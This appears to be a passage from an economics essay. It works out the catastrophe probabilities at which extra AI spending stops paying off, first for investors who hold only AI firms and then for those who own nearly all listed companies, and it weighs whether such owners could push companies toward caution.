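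### Investors who own almost everything

An investor with very broad holdings would also bear much of the damage from an AI catastrophe. In the example of additional computing, the developers and the chip maker together gain $2.5 billion. Suppose these companies are worth $6 trillion, all listed companies, including them, are worth $50 trillion, and a catastrophe would wipe out the value of every company. For an investor who owns the same share of every listed company, the spending would be a bad deal if it raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.005 percentage points. For an investor who owns the same share of only the developers and the chip maker, the threshold would be about 0.042 percentage points.

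For an investor who owns only the AI companies, the break-even probability is $2.5 billion divided by $6 trillion, or about one in 2,400. For an investor who owns the same percentage of every company, it is one in 20,000. The broad owner should therefore reject some spending that the narrower owner would accept, even though both own the chip maker.

Broad owners also share in the benefits of AI. If the spending raised profits at banks, hospitals and other users of AI by another $5 billion, the broad owner's limit would rise to about one chance in 6,700. If the benefits were large enough, the broad owner could want AI to develop faster than the AI companies' own investors do.

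A portfolio also cannot lose more than its whole value, so a fund that considers only returns would treat a disaster that destroyed every company as equally bad whether or not people survived it. The fund's managers bear little of even the financial loss, because most of the money belongs to their clients.

Investors may also find a collapse in AI spending easier to imagine than a catastrophe. A sudden slowdown would lower the value of the developers, Nvidia and the cloud providers together, so a fund that owned them all would lose money immediately. In return, the slowdown would slightly reduce a risk that nobody can measure well.

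If broad owners pressed for caution, they would still have to persuade the companies. The investors who wrote to drug companies during the pandemic probably changed little, and owners of AI shares would also have to deal with founders and boards they cannot replace.
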